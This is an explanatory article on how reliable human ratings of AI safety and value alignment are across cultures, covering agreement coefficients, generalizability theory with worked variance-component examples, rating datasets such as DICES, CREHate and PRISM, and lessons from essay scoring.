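# How reliable human judges of AI value alignment are across cultures

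## Human ratings of AI alignment and what makes them reliable

An alignment evaluation is a test in which people rate an AI model's outputs for safety, acceptability or fit with human values. AI developers use the ratings to compare models and to decide whether a model is fit to release. Raters often disagree. Some of the disagreement comes from individual raters, who may be harsh, lenient or tired, and some comes from the outputs, because some are harder to judge than others. Some may also come from the raters' cultures. Generalizability theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates how much each source contributes and uses those estimates to predict how far one panel's verdict would hold for another.

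Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, report ratings of a social-media comment that begins "Disgusting!" and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need "to wise up". All eight raters living in countries with secular values rated it "not offensive at all", while all five living in countries with more traditional values gave it a higher offensiveness rating.

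Suppose a chatbot had written the comment and a developer wanted to know whether it was safe. A majority vote of the thirteen raters gives "safe", eight to five. Recruiting eight people from the second group and five from the first would have reversed the result. So "safe" may mean only that most of these thirteen people did not mind the comment. Developers usually want it to mean more, for instance that most of the chatbot's users would not mind, or that no sizeable group of them would. The comment is an extreme case, which Saakyan and colleagues picked from a set of more than 4,000, and in groups this small a few lopsided splits will occur by chance.

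### How ratings become a verdict

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe a chatbot evaluation that followed the usual steps. They started with about 8,000 conversations in which people had been instructed to try to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. From these they drew 350, about half previously labelled "safe" and half "unsafe". Each conversation is an item, the unit that a rater reads and scores. The choice of items affects the result. Everyday chats would probably contain far fewer unsafe replies, and raters would agree more often because fewer replies would be debatable.

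Raters then need a rubric, the questions and definitions they use to judge a reply. The DICES raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political opinions and breaches of safety policy, such as promoting a brand. For a companion set of 990 conversations, *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models predict people's answers, condenses these into a single question about whether the reply is unsafe overall, for any reason. One chatbot reply in that set, to someone who had just said they were fine, is "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though". A rater has to decide whether that is considerate or cold, and then whether coldness is a safety matter.

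The choice of a single word in a rubric makes a difference. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked three groups of 72 to 79 people what makes a post "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". Profanity or obscenity came up in 21% of the answers about "offensive" and 12% of those about "hateful". Insults came up in 42 to 44% of the answers about "offensive" and about 60% of those about "toxic". In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) gave half of their raters a definition of extremely offensive language and let the other half rely on their own understanding of it.

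Raters answer on a scale, which varies by study. DICES offered "yes", "no" and "unsure", and Davani and colleagues used five points from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had raters move a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" and recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100, which the raters never saw. A fine scale captures how strongly someone feels but, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, it also makes people harder to compare, since one person's 70 may be another person's 50.

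Most raters in this research come from crowdwork platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. For the 350 conversations, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States and later dropped 19 of them, some for working suspiciously fast and others for giving every conversation the same label. That is a very large panel compared with the three to five raters per item that Aroyo and colleagues say most annotation tasks use. Specialist panels can be just as small. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle adolescents' conversations about mental health, three clinicians from a group of ten rated each of 30 conversations. The researchers used those ratings to choose between two AI models as the automatic scorer, so any quirk the clinicians shared could have influenced which model scored everything afterwards.

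Aggregation combines many answers into one. DICES first combines each rater's answers to the 16 questions, and a single "yes" makes the conversation unsafe for that rater. This rule magnifies mistakes, because a rater who wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of the questions, independently each time, would mark 28% of harmless conversations as unsafe.

Evaluators commonly combine ratings from several people by majority vote or by taking the mean. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, asked five people in each of five countries whether a post was hate speech and used the majority answer as that country's label. Under this rule, a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. Majority vote and the mean can also give different answers about which of two items is worse. Suppose five raters score one reply 0, 0, 0,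 4 and 4, and another 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, where 0 means harmless and 4 is the worst score. The first reply has the higher mean, 1.6 against 0.6, so it is worse by that measure. But if any score above zero counts as an objection, a majority objects only to the second. The verdict on a whole AI model is often the share of its replies that pass, so it also depends on which rule the evaluators chose.

### Reliability and validity

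Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. A panel of raters is reliable if a second panel, recruited in the same way, would reach the same verdicts on the same items. Ratings are valid if they measure what the evaluators want to know, such as whether a reply does harm. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The thermometer is reliable because it is consistent, but its readings are wrong.

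Small panels can look more reliable than they are. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, collected 40 ratings for each safety question on each of 990 chatbot conversations. On about a quarter of the conversations, the raters split almost evenly, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. Three raters drawn at random would all agree on an evenly split question about one time in four, and their ratings alone would not show the wider disagreement.

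More raters would fix that, but a large panel can still agree and be wrong. Lee and colleagues collected posts that included a racist joke that makes sense only to someone who knows that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York. The majority of raters in Australia, Britain, Singapore and the United States labelled it hate speech, but the majority in South Africa did not. Lee and colleagues list the joke among posts that call for culture-specific knowledge, so the most likely explanation is that several South African raters missed the reference. A panel of a hundred people who had never heard of Harlem would all misread the joke, yet they would agree with one another and with a second panel like them.

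The DICES data may contain the same problem on a larger scale. A trust-and-safety specialist also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five others checked the label. The specialists disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these cases (30% of all conversations), the specialists chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". About a hundred ordinary raters judged each conversation, so chance differences in who was recruited can hardly explain such a large gap. Perhaps the ordinary raters missed harms that training helps people to see. Or perhaps the specialists, whose job includes writing the rating guidelines, applied their employer's policy to replies that most users would find harmless. Recruiting more specialists or ordinary raters would not show which explanation is correct.

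Disagreement between cultures is even harder to resolve, because there is often no more accurate measure to check the ratings against. Understanding the Harlem joke requires a fact that some raters didn't know, but both groups presumably understood the comment about the Catholic Church and disagreed about how much respect a church deserves. Davani and colleagues decline to treat any cultural group's labels as more correct than another's. Someone who takes that position cannot say which group was wrong, but can still ask whether a verdict is reliable for a population they name in advance.

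### Agreement coefficients

Researchers usually report the reliability of ratings as a single coefficient, and three are common.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance when they sort items into categories. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each category. The correction matters when unsafe replies are rare. If two raters each mark five replies in 100 as unsafe, with no overlap, they agree on the other 90, but kappa is slightly below zero.

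Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance). It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with numerical scales as well as categories.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in numerical scores that comes from differences between the items being rated. Some versions count a rater's consistent harshness as error, and others ignore it.

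All three equal 1 when agreement is perfect, and none of them identifies the source of disagreement. Suppose two raters in different countries each judge 100 chatbot replies. They agree that 40 are unsafe and 40 are safe, and each finds ten others unsafe that the other rater accepts. Kappa is 0.60. The 20 disagreements might be random slips that a careful second reading would remove, or they might follow a pattern, with one rater objecting to ten jokes about religion and the other to ten pieces of blunt advice about weight. Kappa is the same in both cases because the counts are identical. If one rater is instead stricter, marking 60 replies unsafe where the other marks only 40 of those 60, they still agree on 80 replies, and kappa rises only to 0.62.

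Each cause calls for a different remedy. Averaging over more raters reduces the effect of slips. A statistical correction can adjust for a rater's strictness if that rater has judged enough items. Recruiting more people from the same two countries does not remove a shared difference over religion. With only one rater from each country, nobody could tell whether the pattern reflected a difference between the countries or just between those two people.

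Low agreement in a mixed panel is not by itself evidence of a cultural divide, because agreement can also be low within a single region. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports an overall agreement coefficient of 0.24 among people of varied age, gender and ethnicity who rated AI-generated images for harm, while Davani and colleagues found values between 0.09 and 0.14 within each of eight world regions. The two studies cannot be fairly compared with each other, because both teams deliberately chose items on which earlier raters had split, and leaving out the easy items lowers the coefficients. Rastogi and colleagues did this by first taking the images on which six earlier judgements were split three to three. Generalizability theory replaces the single coefficient with a separate variance component for each source of disagreement.

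### How researchers measure culture

Most of these studies define a rater's culture by country, using where the rater was born, lives or holds citizenship as a proxy for the values they grew up with. Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth or of longest residence to current residence, because a recent immigrant may have had little time to take on local values. They trust nationality less than birth, since raters with two passports may report the one that earns more on a crowdwork platform. Ratings of AI-generated images give some support for preferring birth to nationality. Cultural groups based on country of birth helped predict those ratings, while groups based on nationality did no better than leaving culture out.

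To group countries, Saakyan and colleagues use the Inglehart–Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built from the World Values Survey, a series of national opinion surveys that began in 1981. The map places each country on two axes:

- The traditional–secular axis runs from societies that stress religion, family ties, national pride and deference to authority, and that reject divorce and abortion, to societies that put less weight on all of these.
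- The survival–self-expression axis runs from societies that put economic and physical security first, and have lower levels of trust and tolerance, to societies that stress environmental protection, tolerance of foreigners and of gay people, gender equality and a say in public decisions.

The two axes account for more than 70% of the variation between countries in their average answers to the survey questions behind the map. This figure does not measure how well a person's country predicts that person's views.

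Countries with similar positions on the two axes and a shared history or religion form a cultural zone, such as Catholic Europe, Latin America or the Confucian zone. Zones need not follow geography, and the Philippines belongs to the Latin American one. Cutting both axes at zero gives a coarser division into four quadrants. The eight raters who accepted the comment about the Catholic Church and the five who objected all lived in self-expression countries, but the first group's countries were secular and the second group's were traditional. Saakyan and colleagues explain the split by this difference on the religious axis, though they add that many other splits have no such obvious explanation.

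The map classifies individual raters only coarsely, because it gives everyone from one country the same position. Its secular, survival quadrant also groups the Confucian zone with Orthodox Europe. Some countries are missing from the map because the survey leaves them out, so Saakyan and colleagues had to drop raters born in Jamaica, Sri Lanka, Sudan and other places from one analysis. They also cite critics who find that the map reduces cultures to fixed essences and stigmatises developing countries. A more direct method is to ask raters about their own values. Davani and colleagues gave each rater a questionnaire of 36 statements about moral values, such as loyalty, purity and care, and sorted the raters into six groups by their answers. Every region had members in several of the groups. Such questionnaires take time and money, however, and most datasets record only each rater's country.

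### The datasets behind the evidence

Most of the evidence on how raters differ comes from seven datasets. DICES-350 and DICES-990 are sets of chatbot conversations from Aroyo and colleagues. CREHate is a hate-speech dataset from Lee and colleagues, DIVE is an image dataset from Rastogi and colleagues, and Stanford Toxicity is a dataset of comments from Kumar and colleagues. D3CODE and PRISM are named after their papers.

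| Dataset | Year | Items | Raters | Countries | Who rated what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 2023 | 350 chatbot conversations | 123 (104 after quality checks) | United States | Every rater rated every conversation |
| DICES-990 | 2023 | 990 chatbot conversations | 173 (13 flagged for low quality) | United States, India | Each rater took a subset; 60–70 raters per conversation |
| D3CODE | 2024 | 4,554 social-media comments | 4,309 | 21 countries of residence in eight regions | 40 comments per rater; at least three raters from each region per comment |
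| CREHate | 2023 | 1,580 online posts | 1,061 | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa, United States | Five raters from each country per post |
| PRISM | 2024 | 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models | 1,500 | 75 countries of birth | Each rater rated replies in their own conversations |
| DIVE | 2025 | 1,000 prompts with AI-generated images | 637 | Residents of Britain and the United States, born in about 50 countries | About 50 images per rater; 20–30 or more raters per image |
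| Stanford Toxicity | 2021 | 107,620 social-media comments | 17,280 | United States | Batches of 20 comments; five raters per comment |

These counts come from the original papers, and later analyses often include fewer people. For example, Saakyan and colleagues use 119 of the 173 raters in DICES-990.

What each dataset can show depends on how much its raters' items overlapped, as listed in the last column. In DICES-350 every rater saw every conversation, so researchers can tell a harsh rater from an unsafe conversation, but all the raters lived in one country. PRISM's raters have the widest spread of birthplaces, but they rated no items in common. If someone born in Kenya gives a reply 30 points and someone born in Chile gives another reply 80, the gap may come from the raters, their questions or the AI models that answered. D3CODE and CREHate come closest to what a study of culture needs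 because people from several countries rated the same texts, though each person saw only a small part of the collection. None of the seven datasets has a large group of raters from many countries who all rated the same items.

The raters also have more in common than their range of countries suggests. D3CODE and PRISM admitted only people who said they knew English well, and nearly all the material in the seven datasets is in English. A rater in Egypt who reads English fluently and works on an online platform may differ from most Egyptians in education and outlook. Kirk and colleagues state that PRISM's sample leans towards white, Western and educated people, partly because they added large samples from Britain and the United States.

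Much of the rated text is old, and some of it was not written by an AI model. D3CODE, CREHate and Stanford Toxicity consist of social media posts and comments written by people. The D3CODE comments come from collections published in 2018 and 2019, and the Stanford ones date from December 2019 to August 2020. The DICES conversations involve a chatbot that its developers described in 2022, and the PRISM conversations took place in November and December 2023. The ratings therefore show how much people differ when they judge the same text, not how safe today's AI models are. People may disagree more, or less, about the answers of current models, which are longer and more careful.

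## How generalizability theory divides the variation in ratings

Classical test theory, the older account of reliability in educational testing, splits a score into a true score and a single error term. The error term combines the effects of everything that could have been different, such as the questions, the examiner and the day. *Theory of Generalizability* (Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser, 1963) instead treats reliability as how well one observation generalizes to a universe of observations, meaning all those that would have served the purpose equally well. An investigator who must define that universe can no longer treat error as a single term, because the observation could have been different in several ways.

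A 1978 study of disaster survivors shows why it is useful to divide the variation in ratings by source. Two interviewers each spoke to the same 20 survivors, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, list the variance components, which measure how much each source adds to the variation in single scores. Lasting differences between survivors added 1.84. Disagreement between raters about particular survivors added only 0.27, but differences between interviews with the same survivor added 1.82, apparently because the two interviewers drew out different things. A further 1.58 had no identified source. Adding an interviewer therefore helps more than adding a rater. Starting from one of each, a second interviewer raises the dependability of the ranking from 0.33 to 0.48, while a second rater raises it to 0.40.

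Interviewers and raters are facets here, meaning conditions of measurement that could have been different. A survivor's universe score is the average score they would get across all acceptable interviewers and raters. A G study collects ratings and estimates the variance components. A D study then uses those components to predict how dependable a planned design would be, even if it has more or fewer raters than the G study.

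### Responses and AI models as objects of measurement

What counts as error depends on what the evaluators want to tell apart. Suppose a moderation team has to decide which of a chatbot's replies to block. Its object of measurement is the individual reply, and it wants to measure how much worse some replies are than others. Differences in ratings that come from the rater, the rater's culture or the time of rating count as error.

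When a developer wants to know which of several AI models is safest, the object of measurement is now the model. (Formulas label it p, for the "persons" who take educational tests.) The developer gives every model the same prompts, so each prompt is now an item, and the prompts in the test are a sample of the many that could have been in it. One model may handle medical questions well and religious jokes badly, and another the reverse. A test with mostly medical questions would score the first model too high, so the choice of items is now a source of error.

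The two purposes also require different amounts of data. With 100 prompts and three raters, the developer has 300 ratings of each model, so many of the raters' quirks about particular replies average out. But the moderation team has only three ratings of each reply, however many replies there are.

### A G study worked by hand

The smallest useful example has one facet, raters. Three raters each give four AI models an overall score from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. The numbers are invented.

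| AI model | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

This is a crossed design, because every rater rates every model. Most scores in the table equal the overall mean plus the model's and the rater's deviations from it. Model A and rater 1 are each one point above the overall mean of 3, so A should get 5 from rater 1, and it does. The same sum predicts every score for A and C, but it fails for B and D. These two models have the same mean, so the sum predicts that each rater will score them equally, but rater 2 puts B two points above D, and rater 3 puts D two points above B. The differences between the actual and predicted scores form the residual.

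Next, the analyst computes a mean square for each kind of variation by dividing its sum of squared departures by its degrees of freedom (the number of departures that are free to vary).

- Models: the means depart from 3 by 1, 0, −1 and 0. The squares add up to 2. Multiplying by three raters and dividing by 3 gives 2.
- Raters: the means depart from 3 by 1, 0 and −1. The squares add up to 2. Multiplying by four models and dividing by 2 gives 4.
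- Residual: four scores miss the prediction by one point each. The squares add up to 4, and dividing by 6 gives 0.667.

A mean square is not yet a variance component. The models' means would differ a little even if the models were equally good, since each mean includes three leftovers that do not cancel exactly. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives the equations that remove this excess. Here σ² stands for a variance component, and the subscript names its source:

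σ²p = (2 − 0.667) ÷ 3 raters = 0.444

σ²r = (4 − 0.667) ÷ 4 models = 0.833

σ²residual = 0.667

The components add up to 1.944, the variance of a single score. Less than a quarter of it comes from differences between the models, and 43% comes from some raters being harsher than others.

Two coefficients express what this means for a decision. The generalizability coefficient, G, is for ranking models. The dependability coefficient, Φ (phi), is for the level of a score. With n_r raters,

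G = σ²p ÷ (σ²p + σ²residual/n_r)

Φ = σ²p ÷ (σ²p + σ²r/n_r + σ²residual/n_r)

With one rater, G is 0.444 ÷ 1.111 = 0.40 and Φ is 0.444 ÷ 1.944 = 0.23. With ten raters, they rise to 0.87 and 0.75, because averaging divides the error variance by ten and leaves the variance between models unchanged. G is roughly the expected correlation between the scores of two separately recruited panels of the same size, so two single raters would agree poorly about which model is better.

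Both coefficients depend on how much the models differ, as well as on the raters. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a G of 0.60 for one safety measure, well below the other measures in the same evaluation. The G was low because nearly all the AI models scored close to the maximum and so differed little, not because the raters disagreed unusually. Harder prompts might spread the scores out, but more careful raters would not. Brennan advises reporting the error variances next to the coefficients, so that readers can tell whether a low coefficient comes from rater disagreement or from models that score alike.

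### Why severity lowers Φ but not G

Severity is a rater's tendency to score everything harshly or mildly. In the example, rater 3 is two points harsher than rater 1 on average. If every rater rates every model, a harsh rater lowers every model's score by the same amount, so their order stays the same. This is why the formula for G excludes σ²r.

Differences in rater leniency matter when someone compares a score with a fixed standard. If a model needs 3.5 to pass, rater 1 would pass A, B and D, rater 2 would pass A and B, and rater 3 would pass none. If rater 1 took a point off every score and rater 3 added one, all three raters would average 3, and each would rank the models as before. The models' mean square and the residual would not change, so G for one rater would stay at 0.40, but Φ would rise from 0.23 to 0.40.

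That change also makes the estimate of σ²r negative, at (0 − 0.667) ÷ 4, or −0.167. A variance cannot be negative, but such estimates are common in small studies, and investigators usually replace them with zero. Shavelson and Webb warn that the replacement biases the estimates, and they suggest Bayesian methods, which can rule out negative variances from the start.

How much severity threatens a pass or fail also depends on where the pass mark is. Brennan gives a version of Φ for a particular cut score λ:

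Φ(λ) = (σ²p + (μ − λ)²) ÷ (σ²p + (μ − λ)² + σ²Δ)

Here μ is the average score of all models and σ²Δ is the error in the level of a score, which is (0.833 + 0.667) ÷ 3 = 0.5 for the panel of three. If μ and the pass mark are both 3, Φ(λ) is 0.47. Lowering the pass mark to 1 raises Φ(λ) to 0.90, because hardly any model is then close enough to the mark for a harsh panel to change its result.

*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) shows how large the effect can be when language models are the raters. Lin combined 11 language models with different instructions and scoring rules to make 880 raters, and had each rate the same 189 clinical interviews. Two of these raters were almost equally good at ranking people who screened positive on a questionnaire above those who did not, but at the usual screening threshold one would flag 24 people in 100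 and the other 80. Φ for a single model with one wording and answer format was 0.11. Severity did not explain all the disagreement. Even when Lin made the more accurate raters select equal numbers of people, two raters still disagreed about 18% of the participants. Human raters with a shared rubric may well differ less in severity than the 11 language models did.

Rankings are unaffected by rater severity only in a crossed design. In a nested design, where each AI model has its own rater, model A might rank first because it was assigned rater 1. Severity would then count as error in a ranking too, and the coefficient for one rater per model would be 0.23 for either purpose.

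### Adding items, cultures and occasions

A full alignment evaluation has more facets than raters. Each AI model (p) answers a set of items (i), raters belong to cultures (written r:c, because raters are nested in cultures), and they give their ratings on some occasion (o). To find the error in a ranking, Brennan's rule is to take every component that involves p and at least one facet, and divide it by the number of conditions of each facet in it. A working version for this design is

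relative error = σ²pi/n_i + σ²pc/n_c + σ²pic/(n_i·n_c) + σ²p(r:c)/(n_c·n_r) + σ²po/n_o + σ²residual/(n_i·n_c·n_r·n_o)

where n_r is the number of raters per culture. G is again σ²p ÷ (σ²p + relative error).

No published study reports values for all these components, so the values in the table are invented. In the design, 20 raters from one culture each rate every model's answers to the same 100 items on one occasion.

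| Component | What it means | Invented value | Divided by | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ²p | Some models are better overall | 0.20 | – | – |
| σ²pi | Models do well on different prompts | 0.30 | 100 | 0.0030 |
| σ²pc | Cultures rank the models differently | 0.06 | 1 | 0.0600 |
| σ²pic | Cultures differ over a model's answers to particular prompts | 0.12 | 100 | 0.0012 |
| σ²p(r:c) | Individual raters favour particular models | 0.10 | 20 | 0.0050 |
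| σ²po | The ranking shifts from one occasion to another | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0200 |
| σ²residual | Everything else | 0.90 | 2,000 | 0.0005 |

The errors add up to 0.0897, and G is 0.20 ÷ 0.2897 = 0.69.

The residual is by far the largest component in the table, more than half of the 1.70 total, but it contributes little to the error after averaging over 2,000 ratings. Differences between cultures make up under 4% of the variation in single ratings but two thirds of the error in the final ranking. Averaging over twenty raters from one culture does not reduce the error from σ²pc. Only including more cultures (a larger n_c) does. A D study is used to choose the number of raters, items and cultures.

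The formula simplifies Brennan's rule, which yields 11 error terms for this design. It keeps five of them separate and combines the other six into the residual. One of the six is a rater's settled dislike of one model's answer to one prompt. The formula divides this term by the number of occasions, although rating the same answer on more occasions would not reduce it. The formula therefore overstates reliability when the combined terms are large. The invented set also has no values for severity, item difficulty or other components that affect every model alike, so it can be used to calculate G but not Φ.

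Variance components estimated from real data apply only to the conditions in which they were measured. Brennan cites a study that took 40 people's blood pressure three times in a laboratory and three times at home. The variance between people in upper (systolic) pressure was similar in both places, at 125 in the laboratory and 144 at home. But the variance between readings of the same person was 23 in the laboratory and 229 at home, so a single reading had a Φ of 0.84 in the laboratory and 0.38 at home. Components from ratings of abusive tweets could be just as wrong for ratings of a chatbot's medical advice.

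### Estimating components from real ratings

The hand calculation is an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which is straightforward when every combination of conditions has the same number of ratings. Few of the datasets come close to that, because raters drop out and most rate only a small part of the collection.

Multilevel models handle gaps in the data better. Saakyan and colleagues start from a model in which a rating equals an overall mean plus a rater effect, an item effect and a residual. The software treats the rater effects and item effects as draws from two separate bell curves, rather than estimating each effect freely. The estimated width of the rater curve gives the rater component directly.

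They treat culture differently, which limits what a G study can borrow from them. They add cultural zones as fixed effects, meaning a separate average for each zone. This tests whether people in some zones give harsher ratings, but it does not estimate how much zones differ over particular items, and the zone averages are not a component that can go into the formula. They avoided random effects for some other variables because estimates become imprecise with fewer than about six conditions. CREHate has five countries and DICES-990 has two, so neither dataset could estimate a culture component precisely.

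Many safety ratings are simply "safe" or "unsafe", and such yes-or-no answers add noise however well raters understand the reply. If half of all raters would call a reply unsafe, a single rater's answer has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one in ten would, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A logistic multilevel model accounts for this by using the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of "unsafe" divided by the chance of "safe". Stanford AIMS Lab points out that variance components add up simply on that scale, but that a coefficient computed there leaves out the noise in the yes-or-no answers and so describes an ideal that no real panel reaches. Reports should therefore state which scale a coefficient refers to.

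Another difficulty is that the steps on a scale such as "poor, fair, good, excellent" may not be equal. Researchers usually number the categories and treat them as ordinary scores, which Stanford AIMS Lab considers defensible with five or more fairly even steps. A stricter method assumes an underlying continuous judgement, with cut points between the categories. Each rater can have their own cut points, so that someone who never awards a 5 does not distort the comparison. This kind of model is harder to fit, and when Saakyan and colleagues repeated their analysis with one, the software failed to reach a solution unless they simplified the random effects.

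Small studies give poor estimates whatever the method, a problem Shavelson and Webb call the "Achilles heel" of the theory. Their formula for the sampling error, applied to the hand example, gives σ²p a standard error of about 0.56, which is larger than the estimate of 0.444. The example has only four AI models, too few to conclude with confidence that the models differ at all.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows the same problem in real data. The researchers scored AI models on several safety benchmarks while running them through different scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work. They estimated G at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Leaving out a benchmark that tested for flattery raised the estimate to 0.58, and restoring the data they had excluded lowered it to zero. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 59% of the variance, so a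 model's standing depended heavily on which benchmark was used. The researchers reasonably concluded that their data could not support a single safety score for release decisions.

### Which components a design can separate

If a study's design mixes two components of variation, no statistical method can separate them. In the hand example, the residual contains both lasting preferences, such as rater 2's liking for model B, and slips that rater 2 would not repeat. To separate these, the same person would have to rate the same thing twice.

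Nesting also mixes components. If each AI model has its own raters, a low score may come from raters who are harsh in general or who dislike that model in particular, and the analysis can't estimate these two components separately.

Mixed components are easiest to overlook when a study has only one condition of a facet, such as a single task. In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2000) works through a Californian science test in which students did five practical tasks and three raters scored each one from 0 to 4. The variance component was 0.298 for lasting differences between students, 0.493 for the interaction of student and task, zero for the interaction of student and rater, and 0.148 for the residual. Two raters who scored a single task would have agreed closely, with a correlation of about 0.84, but that correlation counts being good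 at the one task as ability in science. As a measure of that ability, one task with one rater has a G of only 0.32.

An evaluation in a single culture on a single day has the same flaw. With the invented components, the variance between models would appear to be 0.28 instead of 0.20, because σ²pc and σ²po would be counted as real differences between the models. The evaluators would compute a G of 0.97, but the true figure for generalizing to other cultures and occasions is 0.69, and they couldn't detect the error from their data. The higher figure is right only for someone who cares just about that culture and that day, in which case both facets are fixed.

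By these rules, the existing datasets can separate some sources of variation when the object of measurement is a single item. CulturalFrames, one of the datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, contains AI-generated images that people rated for stereotypes.

| Dataset | Design | Components it can separate | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Every rater rates every conversation, in one country | Item, rater | Culture is hidden in the item component |
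| D3CODE, CREHate | Several raters from each region or country rate each text | Item, culture, rater within culture, item by culture | A rater's view of one text, and slips |
| CulturalFrames | Each culture rates its own images | Rater within culture, image within culture | Differences between cultures, and between their images |
| PRISM | Each rater rates their own conversations | Rater, only in part | Conversation, the rater's view of it, and slips |

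In PRISM, even the rater component is doubtful, because a rater's severity is mixed with their choice of topics. In CulturalFrames, adding cultural zones to the model reduced the variance between raters by 18%, more than in any other dataset that Saakyan and colleagues examined. Some of that reduction could come from differences between the images, because no image had raters from two cultures.

People wrote the texts in D3CODE and CREHate, so these datasets contain no AI models to rank. They can help the moderation team judge whether a verdict on one text would hold for other raters and cultures, but the developer needs σ²pc, which cannot be estimated from them. A culture that objects to more texts than another may still rank AI models the same way.

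Almost none of this research repeats its measurements on a second occasion. Brennan found the same gap in educational testing and attributed it to cost and to testing programmes having no routine reason to collect scores twice. He also distinguishes the occasion when a student does the work from the occasion when a rater scores it. Both matter in AI evaluations, because a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow and a rater may judge the same answer differently. If a study generates new answers and collects new ratings at the same time, these two sources of variation can't be separated.

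### Published G studies of AI ratings

No preprint appears to report a G study of alignment ratings that includes raters, items, cultures and occasions together. *Safety Under Scaffolding* treats AI models as the object of measurement but does not include human raters as a facet. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) divides the variation in ratings of AI models into model, rater, their interaction and error. It does this for human raters and for language models that serve as raters, but it has no term for culture or occasion. It also treats its human raters as fixed, so the results apply only to those people.

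The method works on human labels of language. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) applied it to ratings of mathematics lessons in American schools, with segments nested in lessons and lessons nested in teachers. The 63 raters had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to align their standards. On four aspects of teaching, G for a single rating ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. Few alignment evaluations train their raters that thoroughly, but judging a chatbot's reply from its text may be easier than judging a teacher's quality over a whole year from a few minutes of video.

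Aroyo and colleagues' study of 990 conversations has the most suitable design for this analysis, because the raters came from both India and the United States and the team repeated the whole exercise after four months. But only 19 of the 96 raters in the second round had taken part in the first, and six of those 19 lived in India. A change between the rounds could therefore come from the passage of time or from the 77 new raters. The conversations also involved a single chatbot, so the data cannot be used to rank models. The team reported distances between raters' answers but no variance components.

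Some auditors doubt that they could define the universe of acceptable conditions that a generalizability study needs. *ASSERT* (2026), a procedure for auditing generative AI, reports how much a result changes when auditors make different choices, and reserves variance components for cases where someone can defend a list of those conditions. The objection has some force for culture, because there is no agreed list of cultures to sample from, but less for raters and items, which developers already sample whenever they recruit a panel or write a test.

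Cost is probably not the obstacle. Suppose five raters in each of six cultures judged the answers of ten AI models to 40 prompts, then repeated the task a month later. Each rater would read 400 replies per round, slightly more than the 350 conversations that each DICES-350 rater judged, and the study would collect 24,000 ratings in total. Aroyo and colleagues paid for about 79,000 conversation readings in their two rounds.

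## What essay scoring shows about rater disagreement

Essay marking is the longest-studied case of people scoring open-ended text, and educational researchers have estimated many of the variance components that nobody has yet estimated for alignment ratings. Essay raters, like people rating a chatbot's replies, have no answer key and must weigh several qualities at once. However, examiners can train raters to apply one standard, and it is less clear who could set such a standard for values.

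### Raters without a common standard

*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) reports a study of why people disagree about student writing. The researchers had 53 people grade 300 papers by first-year college students. The raters were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. They used nine grades and received no criteria, because the researchers wanted to see how opinions differ when nobody controls the grading.

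No paper received fewer than five different grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine. These figures slightly overstate the disagreement, since a few eccentric raters among the 53 can spread the grades across the scale. The median correlation between pairs of raters is a better measure. It was 0.31, so one rater's grades would predict only about a tenth of the variation in another's.

Averaging scores across raters makes them much more reliable. If every pair of raters correlated at 0.31, the mean of two raters would have a G of 0.47, the mean of nine would reach 0.80, and the mean of all 53 would reach 0.96. A large panel can therefore produce a ranking of papers that a second panel would largely reproduce, even when the members of each panel barely agree, as long as both panels come from the same mixture of people.

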